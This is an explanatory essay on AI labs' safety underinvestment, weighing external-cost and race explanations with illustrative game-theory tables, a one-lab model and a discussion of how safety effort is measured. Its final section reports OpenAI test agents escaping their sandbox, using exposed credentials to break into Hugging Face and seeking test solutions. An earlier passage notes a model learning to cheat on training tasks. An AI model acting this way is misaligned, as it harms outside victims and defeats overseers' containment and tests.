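# Why AI labs underinvest in safety: external cost or race, and what each diagnosis means for the remedy

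## Two explanations of why AI labs spend too little on safety

Artificial intelligence (AI) labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable AI models. A lab's safety effort is the money, computing power, staff and testing time it chooses to put into lowering the risk that its models do harm, plus the delay it accepts while that work goes on. Economists and AI researchers have offered two explanations of why this effort might be lower than it should be. One is that much of the harm from a careless release falls on people outside the lab, who cannot make the lab pay for it. The other is that a lab that slows down to test falls behind its rivals.

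Suppose a lab has finished a model and could release it today or test it for three more months. Waiting would postpone $30 million in sales (all dollar figures here are illustrative). The testing would prevent $100 million of expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. The lab itself would bear only $10 million of that harm, through lawsuits, refunds and damage to its reputation. The other $90 million would fall on people who never dealt with the lab, such as victims of a fraud that the model made easier. The lab weighs its own $10 million against the $30 million in postponed sales and releases the model today, as it would even if it had no competitors.

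Now suppose that the lab itself would bear all the harm. The testing would save it $50 million in expected losses, and a lab alone in its market would give up $30 million for that. But a rival is about to release a similar model, and customers worth $40 million will move to the rival if it releases first. Waiting would now cost the lab $70 million and save it $50 million, so it releases today, although it would have preferred that both labs wait.

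The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review commissioned by governments, classes both problems as market failures. Its example of harm to outsiders is the use of an AI system to make sexual images of someone without their consent, where the developer doesn't pay for the harm to the victim. Its example of competitive pressure is the decision just described, in which a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors.

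Both explanations appear in an early paper on the subject, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while all three were at OpenAI. They began with the ordinary reasons a company has to make safe products, which are customers, liability law and regulation. They argued that these reasons are weaker for AI, partly because the harm so often falls on third parties, and that competition lowers safety effort further because speed is worth more to a company with rivals. They called the outcome a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all took care, but each expects to gain by not doing so. They presented this as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, not a forecast.

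### External cost, relative gain and race

An external cost is harm that a lab's choice causes to others and that the lab doesn't pay for. Pollution is the standard example. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) describes a polluter who considers only the direct costs and profits of production. Those costs leave out the harm to the health and comfort of a homeowner near the smokestack, so they are lower than society's costs and the factory produces too much. The same gap leads labs to put too little effort into safety. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) points out that the benefits of safe AI reach everyone, while the company that does the safety work pays for it. A company can also free-ride by leaving the work to others and enjoying the results.

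A relative gain is the advantage of being ahead of rivals, so one lab's gain is another's loss. For example, a lab makes a relative gain when it wins a rival's customers by releasing its model a month earlier. But it can sell the model to people who had never used one without leaving any other lab worse off.

A race is competition that rewards labs for getting ahead of their rivals quickly, so each lab's best level of safety effort depends on what the others do. Dafoe (2022) writes in *AI Governance* that actors who see large gains from being ahead of others may cut corners and expose the world to risks they would otherwise avoid. His commercial examples are Boeing's handling of its 737 MAX airliner and Uber's effort to catch up in self-driving cars.

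Competition becomes a race only if being first brings an advantage. Askell and colleagues note that the first company may keep customers who would find it hard to switch, and may secure scarce chips, data and researchers. But they also note that a company that arrives second can build on the leader's research and knows more about the market and the rules. Where these advantages cancel the benefit of being first, the race explanation is no longer convincing, but any external cost remains.

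### Who bears the loss

The table sorts the losses from an early release by who bears them, and marks the ones each diagnosis is about.

| Who bears it | The loss | Does the lab count it? | External cost | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | Lawsuits, refunds, damaged reputation | Yes | | |
| Its users | Harm from a model that fails or misleads them | In part, through prices, reputation and liability | ✓ (the part the lab does not pay for) | |
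| Its rivals | Customers and leadership that pass to the faster lab | Only as its own gain | | ✓ |
| Its rivals | Their share of a catastrophe that hits every lab | No | ✓ | |
| The public | Fraud, cyberattacks, accidents, catastrophe | Only where the law makes it pay | ✓ | |

Users get a partial mark because a market can protect them up to a point. Customers who can judge how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one. Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers of AI can judge this, since even specialists struggle to explain what a complex model does. Bystanders can't put this pressure on the price because they aren't the ones buying. The paper gives the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which put at risk pedestrians who, unlike the people in the car, had not chosen it.

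When one lab speeds up, its rivals can lose in two ways. They can lose customers, which is the other side of the faster lab's relative gain. They also face a greater danger of a catastrophe that would harm everyone. The shared-hazard externality is the part of this added danger that falls on the other labs. It is narrower than external cost, which also includes the danger to the public.

An economist might rightly object that a race is an externality too, because a lab that speeds up takes winnings from its rivals and ignores their loss. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency*, analyzed this effect for firms entering a market. If a new firm causes existing ones to produce less, part of its income is business it took from them, so entry is worth more to the new firm than to society, and too many firms tend to enter. They named this the business-stealing effect.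 *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* tried to measure the resulting waste with data from 135 American metropolitan markets, and noted that lower prices or more variety can offset it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the term "business stealing" to AI labs that compete for commercial leadership, and Dafoe writes of "negative externalities from competition".

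So calling the problem an "externality" doesn't settle which diagnosis is right. A rival's loss of customers is not by itself a reason to intervene. Price wars also take customers from slower firms, and Askell and colleagues point out that they mostly benefit buyers. An AI race does damage because labs give up testing in order to win. In practice, people disagree about who bears the external cost and whether a lab's best choice depends on what its rivals do.

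### The two cases in numbers

The next table uses the figures from the opening example to show what each of two labs makes by releasing today or waiting three months. Each makes $100 million if both release today. In the external-cost case, a lab that waits gives up $30 million in sales and avoids $10 million of its own losses, so it makes $80 million. In the race case, a lab that waits gives up the same $30 million but avoids $50 million of its own losses, so it makes $120 million if both labs wait. If only one waits, $40 million moves from that lab to the other.

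| Lab A | Lab B | External-cost case: profit of A, B | External-cost case: harm to the public | Race case: profit of A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 80, 80 | 0 | 120, 120 |
| Waits | Releases | 80, 100 | 90 | 80, 140 |
| Releases | Waits | 100, 80 | 90 | 140, 80 |
| Releases | Releases | 100, 100 | 180 | 100, 100 |

*Millions of dollars. The harm to the public is the avoidable part, which testing would prevent.*

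In the external-cost case, Lab A earns 80 by waiting and 100 by releasing, whatever Lab B does. In the race case, Lab A's earnings also depend on Lab B's choice. If Lab B waits, Lab A earns 120 by waiting and 140 by releasing. If Lab B releases, those earnings fall to 80 and 100. The race case is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

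In each of these comparisons, Lab A's payoff is 20 higher if it releases early. An observer who saw only that both labs released on the same day could not tell which case they were in.

The two cases differ in what the labs would choose if they acted together. In the race case, each lab gets 120 if both wait and 100 if both release, so waiting is the joint optimum, the best choice for the labs as a group. In the external-cost case, the joint optimum is to release. Waiting is still the social optimum, the best choice when everyone is counted, because it leaves the two labs 40 worse off in total but the public 180 better off.

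Trust does not rescue the prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues treat the choice as a bet on the other company. If Lab A believes that Lab B will wait with probability *p*, it should wait only if

120*p* + 80(1 − *p*) > 140*p* + 100(1 − *p*).

The right-hand side is larger by 20 for every value of *p*, so Lab A releases even if it is sure Lab B will hold back. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) claims that AI development has this structure. A company may capture the market by accelerating if its competitors hold back, and may need to accelerate to keep its place if they accelerate too.

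The result in this example depends on how much the business at stake is worth. If it were worth less than $20 million, each lab would do better to wait whatever the other did, and there would be no dilemma. If a lab lost much more by falling behind than it gained by getting ahead, its best move could be to copy its rival, as in the game called the stag hunt. Real labs also choose how many weeks to test, which a table with two options cannot show. The best number of weeks can depend on the rival's schedule, even where a lab is always tempted to release somewhat early.

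A race can exist without any external cost. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a short, stylised contest against a rival. Unsafe development endangered only the player who chose it, so nobody could shift harm onto the public. Unsafe choices were still associated with the rival's behaviour and the player's position in the race. This evidence is modest because the analysis was exploratory and does not establish cause.

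### Both causes at once

Real labs may well face both problems. According to *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft about competition between states, the older literature shows that externalities and competition each increase risk-taking and can together produce a race to the bottom.

Models that combine the two explanations differ on how far fear of a catastrophe restrains the racers. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to build AI with general human-level abilities, the disaster enters every player's payoff in the same way. It therefore cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying, and a worse disaster gives no player a stronger reason to wait. Gan's model assumes that each lab's own speed adds to the danger. Each lab takes into account part of the danger it adds, one third if there are three labs, and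 weighs this against the full benefit of arriving sooner and a better chance at the prize. How far fear restrains a lab depends on whether it believes that its own restraint would make the catastrophe less likely. If it does not, it has little reason to slow down, even if it fears for its own survival.

Reducing the external cost can also weaken a race. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they also profit from reaching the market early. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make these companies pay for more of the harm they cause, which raises the minimum level of safety any of them will accept.

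### Why the diagnosis matters for the remedy

A government can address an external cost by charging or regulating each lab separately. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax polluters by the amount of harm they do to others. A $90 million charge on early release would leave Lab A with $10 million if it released early and $80 million if it waited, so it would wait whether or not Lab B faced the same charge. Helbling also describes Ronald Coase's 1960 alternative, in which the affected parties bargain directly with the polluter. That requires clear rights, low negotiating costs and good information on both sides, and the people an AI model might harm are too many, and too hard to identify beforehand, to bargain with the lab.

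Fixing a race requires a rule that binds all the rivals. If a regulator makes only Lab A wait in the race case, Lab A drops from 100 to 80, while Lab B rises to 140 and tests no more than before. Gan's model uses illustrative numbers for three labs and leaves out losses to the public. In that model, one lab slowing alone to the jointly best pace achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction achieved when all three are bound to that pace. Fear of being the only one to slow down is also the labs' objection in the 2026 debate over pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up.

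A rule that makes both labs wait gives each of them $120 million, so both have reason to welcome it. The rule still needs enforcement, because each lab could earn $20 million more by breaking it while the other complied. A fine of more than $20 million would be enough if it applied to both labs. In the external-cost case, the labs would refuse to sign any such agreement, because waiting would cost each of them $20 million and all the benefit would go to other people.

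## Establishing that a lab spends too little

Saying that a lab spends too little on safety implies some level that would be enough. The safety shortfall is the gap between a lab's effort and the effort that a stated benchmark requires. Two people can agree on every fact about a lab and still disagree about the shortfall because they use different benchmarks.

### Three benchmarks

One benchmark is what the lab would do if it had no rivals. The other two are the joint optimum and the social optimum.

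Suppose the first month of testing would prevent $32 million of expected harm to the lab itself, $16 million to its only rival and $128 million to the public. Each further month prevents half as much as the month before, because testers find the most obvious faults first. Each month of delay costs the lab $10 million in profit and its customers $10 million in benefits from the model. If the rival is ready to release, each month also moves $15 million of profit from the lab to the rival. A month of testing is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than its cost.

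| Whose gains and losses count | Harm prevented, month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Cost of each month | Months worth testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's, facing a rival | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 25 | 1 |
| The lab's, with no rivals | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| All labs' (joint optimum) | 48 | 24 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Everyone's (social optimum) | 176 | 88 | 44 | 22 | 11 | 20 | 4 |

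*Illustrative figures, in millions of dollars except for the last column.*

The lab that faces a rival stops after one month because a second month would save it $16 million but cost it $25 million. The $15 million that moves to the rival is a relative gain, so it doesn't count when working out what is best for the two labs together.

A lab that tested for two months would meet the no-rivals benchmark but not the other two. Three months would be as much as the labs as a group could want, but a fourth would still leave society better off. A lab can therefore be right that competition has not lowered its standards even if a critic is also right that it tests too little.

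The no-rivals benchmark helps to show whether competition has changed what a lab does. The joint optimum shows whether the labs themselves would gain if they all did more. Askell and colleagues describe an extreme shortfall from the joint optimum, in which companies cut their investment in responsible development until winning the race is barely worthwhile.

Competition can also push safety effort up. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The firms bear the cost when the chatbot goes wrong. A firm that trains it to be safer lowers its own costs and takes business from the others, so the firms invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. They may still invest less than would maximize "market welfare", which adds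 the benefit to consumers to the industry's profit. For two firms with moderately similar products, if doubling the safety data halves the risk of accidents, Tsoy's formulas put the firms' safety data 15 percent above the level that maximizes industry profit and 13 percent below the level that maximizes market welfare. Market welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers, and the model leaves out catastrophes, so a firm could reach the market-welfare level and still fall short of the social optimum.

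The provider, the party in this model that most resembles an AI lab, may also invest too little. Its safety work helps every firm that uses its AI model, but it captures only part of the gain when it bargains over fees. This shortfall can occur without a rival lab or any harm to the public, so finding a shortfall is not enough to identify its cause.

### Measuring safety effort

Money would be the simplest measure, but public figures on spending rarely separate safety from everything else. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, divides spending at Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research computing, other computing, staff and other costs, with no separate category for safety. Even the total for Anthropic in 2025, about $9.7 billion, is an estimate based on press reports of the company's projections. A safety budget would also rise with salaries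 and chip prices, even if the lab did no more safety work.

Safety's share of a lab's compute, the computing power used to train and run its models, depends on which total the assessor divides by. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. A safety team with $50 million of compute would have had 1 percent of the first figure and 10 percent of the second. Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute.

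OpenAI made a public promise in this form in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about half a dozen anonymous sources who said that the team never received anything close to that and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 and did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

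The promise was hard to check even from inside OpenAI. One source told Kahn that the company never explained whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth. On the last reading, a small allocation in the first year would not have broken the promise. The 20 percent was also a share of a fixed amount, the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. At that rate, 20 percent of one year's spending is less than 1 percent of the spending three years later.

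Staff numbers, too, depend on which jobs count as safety work. In an opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A headcount also doesn't measure what those people can do. Superalignment had about 25 members at the end, but one of Kahn's sources said that a lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. When its co-leader Ilya Sutskever left, the team lost the only member with enough standing to win arguments over compute. Fortune (2024) later named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI, including its cofounder John Schulman. A lab could replace people like these with newcomers and report the same headcount.

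Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) gives a rare published figure. Starting in April, the company temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also switched from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. If all 150 engineers spent three months on the effort, they put in about 38 person-years. That is less than twice the roughly 21 person-years that a team of 25 would have put in over the ten months Superalignment existed, even though the headcount is six times as large.

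The length of testing before release is a poor measure of its quality. In two weeks, a lab can use ten testers or a hundred, and old tests or new ones. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) uses a theoretical model to predict that, without outside evaluators, labs under market pressure invest less in tests for new kinds of danger. Such a lab could test every model for the same number of days and still learn less each time.

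Counting the days before public release also misses the time when a lab's own staff are already using the model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades nine AI companies, recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before its staff use a model widely. Testing also does little good if a bad result cannot stop a release. The institute found no procedure at xAI that connects crossing a danger threshold to the decision to release.

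The delay a lab accepts for safety is a sacrifice that the other measures miss, but to measure it, an assessor has to know when the lab would otherwise have released the model. A lab could present a missed deadline or a shortage of chips as caution. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training after it saw signs that a model was learning to cheat on its tasks. In April it stopped changing its training environments (the sets of tasks its models practice on) for about a month. An outsider can't work out from either figure, or from the length of a longer pause in training, how much later a model came out, since other work could continue in the meantime.

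### Work that serves both safety and the product

During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of its training environments for faults. Some rewarded cheating and others contained broken tasks. Repairing them can make a model less likely to misbehave and better at its job. The engineers' work also served both safety and commercial purposes. Better security makes it harder for criminals to misuse a model and for competitors to steal it, and customers will pay for reliability whether or not they care about catastrophes. The travel agencies in Tsoy's example have a commercial reason to stop a chatbot from giving bad legal advice about a canceled booking, because bad advice would damage their reputation.

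Any total therefore depends on how the lab classifies such work. Suppose a lab of 1,000 people has 40 who work only on safety and 160 whose work serves both purposes. Its safety share is 4 percent on a narrow count and 20 percent on a broad one, so it could report a fivefold increase just by switching from the narrow count to the broad one.

The broad count is better for comparing effort with a benchmark, because a precaution lowers risk whatever the lab's motive. The narrow count is more useful for judging the lab's incentives, since the lab would have done much of the work it excludes for commercial reasons alone. Both counts can hide a neglected danger. A lab could assign all 160 people to making its chatbot polite and accurate while doing little to stop criminals from using it to break into computers.

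Anyone can count a lab's published papers as a substitute for spending figures, but the count may overstate safety's share of the lab's research. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an online discussion of one such count, a commenter objected that leading labs rarely share research that improves their most capable models, though many still publish safety work.

### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades what companies do instead of what they spend. For its summer 2026 index, seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On existential safety, which includes a company's strategy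 for preventing catastrophe from highly advanced AI, the best grade was a D+.

The grades are useful evidence of weak practice, but nobody can use them to calculate how many more dollars or months of testing a lab should have spent. The indicators cover whistleblower policies and watermarks as well as tests for dangerous capabilities, and each expert decides how much weight to give them. A company that discloses little may also get a worse grade than its work deserves. The experts grade against absolute standards, but the socially optimal level of spending also depends on what users lose by waiting.

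Changes in score between editions need similar care. xAI's score fell from 1.17 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to 0.65 in a later edition, on a scale where an A is 4. The drop may partly reflect two indicators the institute added between the editions, on safety incidents and military use. The institute's most direct finding about effort is that it saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

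### Direct studies of safety investment

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were "currently lacking". Later work has added theory, grades and rough counts. Tsoy derives levels of investment from assumptions about costs and competition, without data on what labs spend. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition and the struggle to stay in business lead companies to take less care against rare disasters than is socially optimal. It infers this from companies' incentives, without measuring their spending.

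Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the infrastructure for responsible AI is growing, but more slowly than deployment. This is a warning sign, but it doesn't establish a shortfall, because a lab need not repeat every test each time its model gains more users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that evidence is limited on whether the safety measures leading developers have adopted voluntarily are effective in the long term. None of these works compares a lab's safety spending with a benchmark, so the gap that the 2025 report identified remains.

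### What an assessor would need to see

An outside assessor would have to name both the benchmark and the danger, since a lab can do enough about offensive replies and too little about cyberattacks. The assessor would also need the lab's records of staff time and compute for each project, with dual-purpose work listed separately. Testing records should include the results and the release date planned before testing began. Labs hold most of this information, so an assessor needs their cooperation or an audit law.

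These records show how much a lab does, but not whether doing more would be worthwhile. For that, the assessor needs an estimate of how much harm a further precaution would prevent, who would otherwise bear that harm, and what the lab and its users would lose from the delay. Rejected requests for chips or testing time, like those Kahn described, are valuable evidence because they show a specific step the lab could have taken. To judge a lab against the no-rivals benchmark, the assessor also needs evidence of what the lab would have done without competitors, such as plans it made before a rival appeared.

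The assessor only has to show that one more step would prevent more harm than it costs, not find the best level of effort. In the example above, a second month of testing would prevent $88 million of harm to everyone and cost $20 million, so the lab that stopped after one month would fail the social benchmark even if the true harm were only a quarter of the estimate. It would also fail the no-rivals benchmark, because the same month would save the lab $16 million and cost it $10 million. If the true saving were below $10 million, the lab would have no shortfall on that benchmark.

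## Diagnosing an external cost

To diagnose an external cost, an assessor must work out how much of the harm from an accident the lab itself would bear. The smaller that share, the less reason the lab has to spend on safety.

### A model with one lab

Consider a single lab that is deciding how much to spend on preventing one kind of serious accident. If it spends nothing, the probability of an accident is *p*₀. If it spends an amount *s*, the probability falls to

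*p*₀ · exp(−*s*/*k*),

where exp is the exponential function and *k* measures how expensive safety is. Each further *k* of spending removes about 63 percent of whatever risk is left, so the first billion dollars does much more good than the fifth. An accident would do total harm *H*. The lab bears a share *θ* (the Greek letter theta) of that harm, and other people bear the rest. If *θ* is 1, the lab pays for everything and there is no external cost.

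The lab wants to keep the sum of its spending and its own expected losses as low as possible:

*s* + *θ* · *H* · *p*₀ · exp(−*s*/*k*).

It should keep spending until one more dollar saves it exactly one dollar. At any level of spending, one more dollar saves the lab *θ* · *H* · *p*₀ · exp(−*s*/*k*) / *k*. Setting this equal to 1 and solving for *s* gives the lab's private choice, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

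private choice = *k* · ln(*p*₀ · *θ* · *H* / *k*).

The social optimum counts all the harm, whoever bears it, so *θ* becomes 1:

social choice = *k* · ln(*p*₀ · *H* / *k*).

Subtracting the first from the second leaves the shortfall:

gap = *k* · ln(1/*θ*).

Suppose *k* is $1 billion, *p*₀ is 10 percent, *H* is $1,000 billion and *θ* is 5 percent. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real lab. With no precautions, the expected harm would be $100 billion, and the lab would bear $5 billion of it. The lab spends about $1.6 billion, while the social optimum is about $4.6 billion. Expected harm is about $20 billion at the lab's level of spending and $1 billion at the social optimum. Spending another $3 billion would reduce expected harm by about $19 billion, but the lab would receive less than $1 billion of that benefit.

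The next table repeats the calculation for other values of *θ*.

| Lab's share of the harm (*θ*) | Lab spends | Shortfall from the social optimum | Chance of an accident | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 4.6 | 10% | 100 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 3.0 | 2% | 20 |
| 20% | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 0.7 | 0.2% | 2 |
| 100% | 4.6 | 0 | 0.1% | 1 |

*Illustrative figures, in billions of dollars except for the percentages.*

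These formulas include no rivals, so a lab that bears 5 percent of the harm meets the no-rivals benchmark exactly. It is still $3 billion short of the social optimum. The lab has paid for every precaution that was worth its cost to the company, but the next $1 million it spent would prevent $20 million of harm.

The gap depends on *k* and *θ* but not on *p*₀ or *H*, so two people who disagree tenfold about the chance of an accident can still agree on how much more the lab should spend, as long as they agree on its share of the harm and on how expensive safety is. A rough figure for *θ* is often good enough, because halving it adds only about $0.7 billion to the gap. The formula stops working when the lab spends nothing, either because its share is very small, as in the first row of the table, or because safety is very expensive. If *k* were $10 billion, a lab that bore 5 percent of the harm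 would spend nothing, while the social optimum would be about $23 billion.

The weakest assumption is probably that money always buys the same proportional reduction in risk. If nobody knows how to make a kind of system safe, another billion dollars may achieve very little, and the lab may have to wait or not build the system.

The model also assumes that the lab knows how risky its system is. Askell and colleagues point out that an overconfident company may underinvest because it thinks its system is safer than it is. Suppose the lab bore all the harm but believed the starting risk was 1 percent when it was 10 percent. It would spend $2.3 billion, half of what it should, even with no external cost. An observer who looked only at the lab's budget could easily attribute the shortfall to an external cost.

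### Benefits that the lab doesn't capture

An advocate for the labs could reply that other people also get much of the benefit of the labs' products. This matters when safety effort means delaying a product, because customers can't use it in the meantime.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model a single developer that can release a possibly unsafe technology at once or test it first. They find that the developer's incentives match society's only if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. Suppose a safe product would earn a lab $1 billion and give customers $3 billion of value beyond what they pay, while an unsafe product would do $100 billion of harm. In the simplest version of the model, the lab either releases the product now or never does. A lab that bears 5 percent of the harm would then release the product if the chance that it is unsafe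 were below 17 percent. If the lab counted everyone's gains and losses, the limit would be about 4 percent.

The lab would apply the 4 percent limit on its own if it bore a quarter of the harm, since it also gets a quarter of the benefit. If it bore half, it would hold the product back unless the risk were below 2 percent, which is more cautious than society would want. The same condition, equal shares of harm and benefit, holds in the fuller version of the model, where the lab can test first and withdraw a product that turns out to be dangerous.

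A low *θ* alone therefore doesn't show that a lab releases its products too early. That also depends on how much of the benefit the lab captures. A lab that bears 5 percent of the harm would have the right incentives if it captured only 5 percent of the benefit. Capturing little of the benefit is a much weaker defense for skipping precautions that cost the lab money but don't delay or weaken the product, because customers lose nothing when the lab pays for, say, a better-isolated test environment.

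### What sets the lab's share

When a lab causes harm, victims can sue it, regulators can fine it, and customers can leave or pay less. Askell and colleagues argue that a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years has good reason to treat their losses as its own. They also explain why this pressure may be weaker in AI.

Buyers who can't judge in advance how safe an AI model is could wait to see which products fail, but they and the public would have to live through the failures first. That is a poor way to learn about irreversible accidents. Relying on reputation has a similar weakness, because a failure hurts a lab's reputation only if people hear about it and connect it with the lab. Askell and colleagues also cite evidence that the link between safety failures and lost reputation is less simple than economists often assume.

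Victims who were never customers have to rely on the law. Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. A victim may struggle to trace the harm to a particular design choice, especially when the developer hasn't fully disclosed how it manages risk. Responsibility may also be split among the developer, the company that turned the model into an application, the business that deployed it and the user. AI agents, models that use tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision, add to the uncertainty.

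Some harm is so diffuse that no victim has a lawsuit worth bringing. Askell and colleagues give the example of people losing trust in what they read online. Many companies' systems might contribute, and no reader could prove how much any one of them had harmed her. Future generations cannot sue a lab today or refuse to buy its products.

Even a victim with a strong case can collect no more than the lab has. A lab that can't pay for all the harm it causes is called judgment-proof, and liability deters it too little. Askell and colleagues note that if a company's ability to pay caps its own expected cost from a catastrophe, it may give too little weight to the worst outcomes. The harm may also be too large for any insurer to cover.

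Suppose the law made the lab pay for all the harm it caused, but the lab had only $50 billion. The other figures are the same as before.

| Total harm (*H*) | Lab's share (*θ*) | Lab spends | Social optimum | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 100 | 50% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 1.6 | 6.9 | 5.3 |

*Illustrative figures, in billions of dollars except for the percentages.*

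Once the harm exceeds $50 billion, the lab spends the same amount on safety however much worse the accident could be, because it loses everything either way. This also limits the earlier finding that the gap doesn't depend on *H*, since a lab with limited assets can pay a smaller share of the harm from a larger accident.

When several of these causes are present, it can be hard to tell which one limits what the lab pays. Suppose victims of a $1,000 billion accident could trace 40 percent of the harm to the lab, and courts awarded them half of that. The lab would owe $200 billion, but with assets of $50 billion it would pay only 5 percent of the total harm. If the law became clearer and the award doubled to $400 billion, the lab would still pay $50 billion and would have no reason to spend more on safety. An assessor who blamed unclear law for the low *θ* would be right that the law was unclear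 but would miss that the lab's limited assets were holding down its safety spending.

The people who run a lab may also care about the harm for its own sake. Askell and colleagues treat companies as if they cared only about profit, but they call this a worst case and don't find it plausible. Even modest concern makes a large difference in the one-lab model. If the managers of the lab that bears 5 percent of the harm counted each dollar of other people's losses as 10 cents of their own, the effective *θ* would rise to 14.5 percent, and the lab would spend about $2.7 billion instead of $1.6 billion. Assuming that such a lab cares only about profit would therefore overstate the shortfall, but the lab would still spend $1.9 billion less than the social optimum.

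Askell and colleagues add that market pressure and liability may do little if AI progress comes in a sudden leap. A company far ahead of everyone else might gain so much power that it no longer needed its customers' approval. Liability works only if courts can still enforce their judgments after an accident.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the tests measured how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and had meant to keep the agents off the internet. Starting on July 8, the agents reached the internet through a flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software.

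Some of the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their test problems. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and used them to enter parts of the company's systems between July 11 and July 13. They obtained more credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also exploited one other company's service. OpenAI describes this as an unintended result of the models' attempts to solve the tests.

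*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's staff had to reconstruct the attack from about 17,600 logged events, rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials. They found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, so the harm to the many developers who rely on the site was probably small. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial AI tools, but Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that these would not process the attack code because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to run an open model on its own computers instead.

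OpenAI says that the attack did not affect its own customers' data or its products. But it paid for a long investigation, outside advisers and stronger security, and later lost time by pausing some of its training. The expense and delay give OpenAI a reason to prevent another attack, but they do not compensate Hugging Face.

Hugging Face might have recovered its losses in court, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to try. *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian report on an interview he gave to CNN, explains that the company has about 200 employees and neither the resources nor the wish for a long legal fight with the largest AI developers. Delangue instead asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power for researchers to develop better defenses, and to release full records of what the agents did. OpenAI had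 not publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs wrote about them in late July, though Delangue told CNN that the two companies were having good talks. The $100 million is a proposed contribution to future security, so it is a poor guide to Hugging Face's losses from the attack.

This looks like a favorable case for making a lab pay. The one main victim knew it had been attacked, and OpenAI could easily have afforded compensation, so it wasn't judgment-proof. But the harm could have been hard to trace. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement about the break-in and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models five days later. If a lab had kept quiet, the victim might have taken much longer to find out who was responsible.

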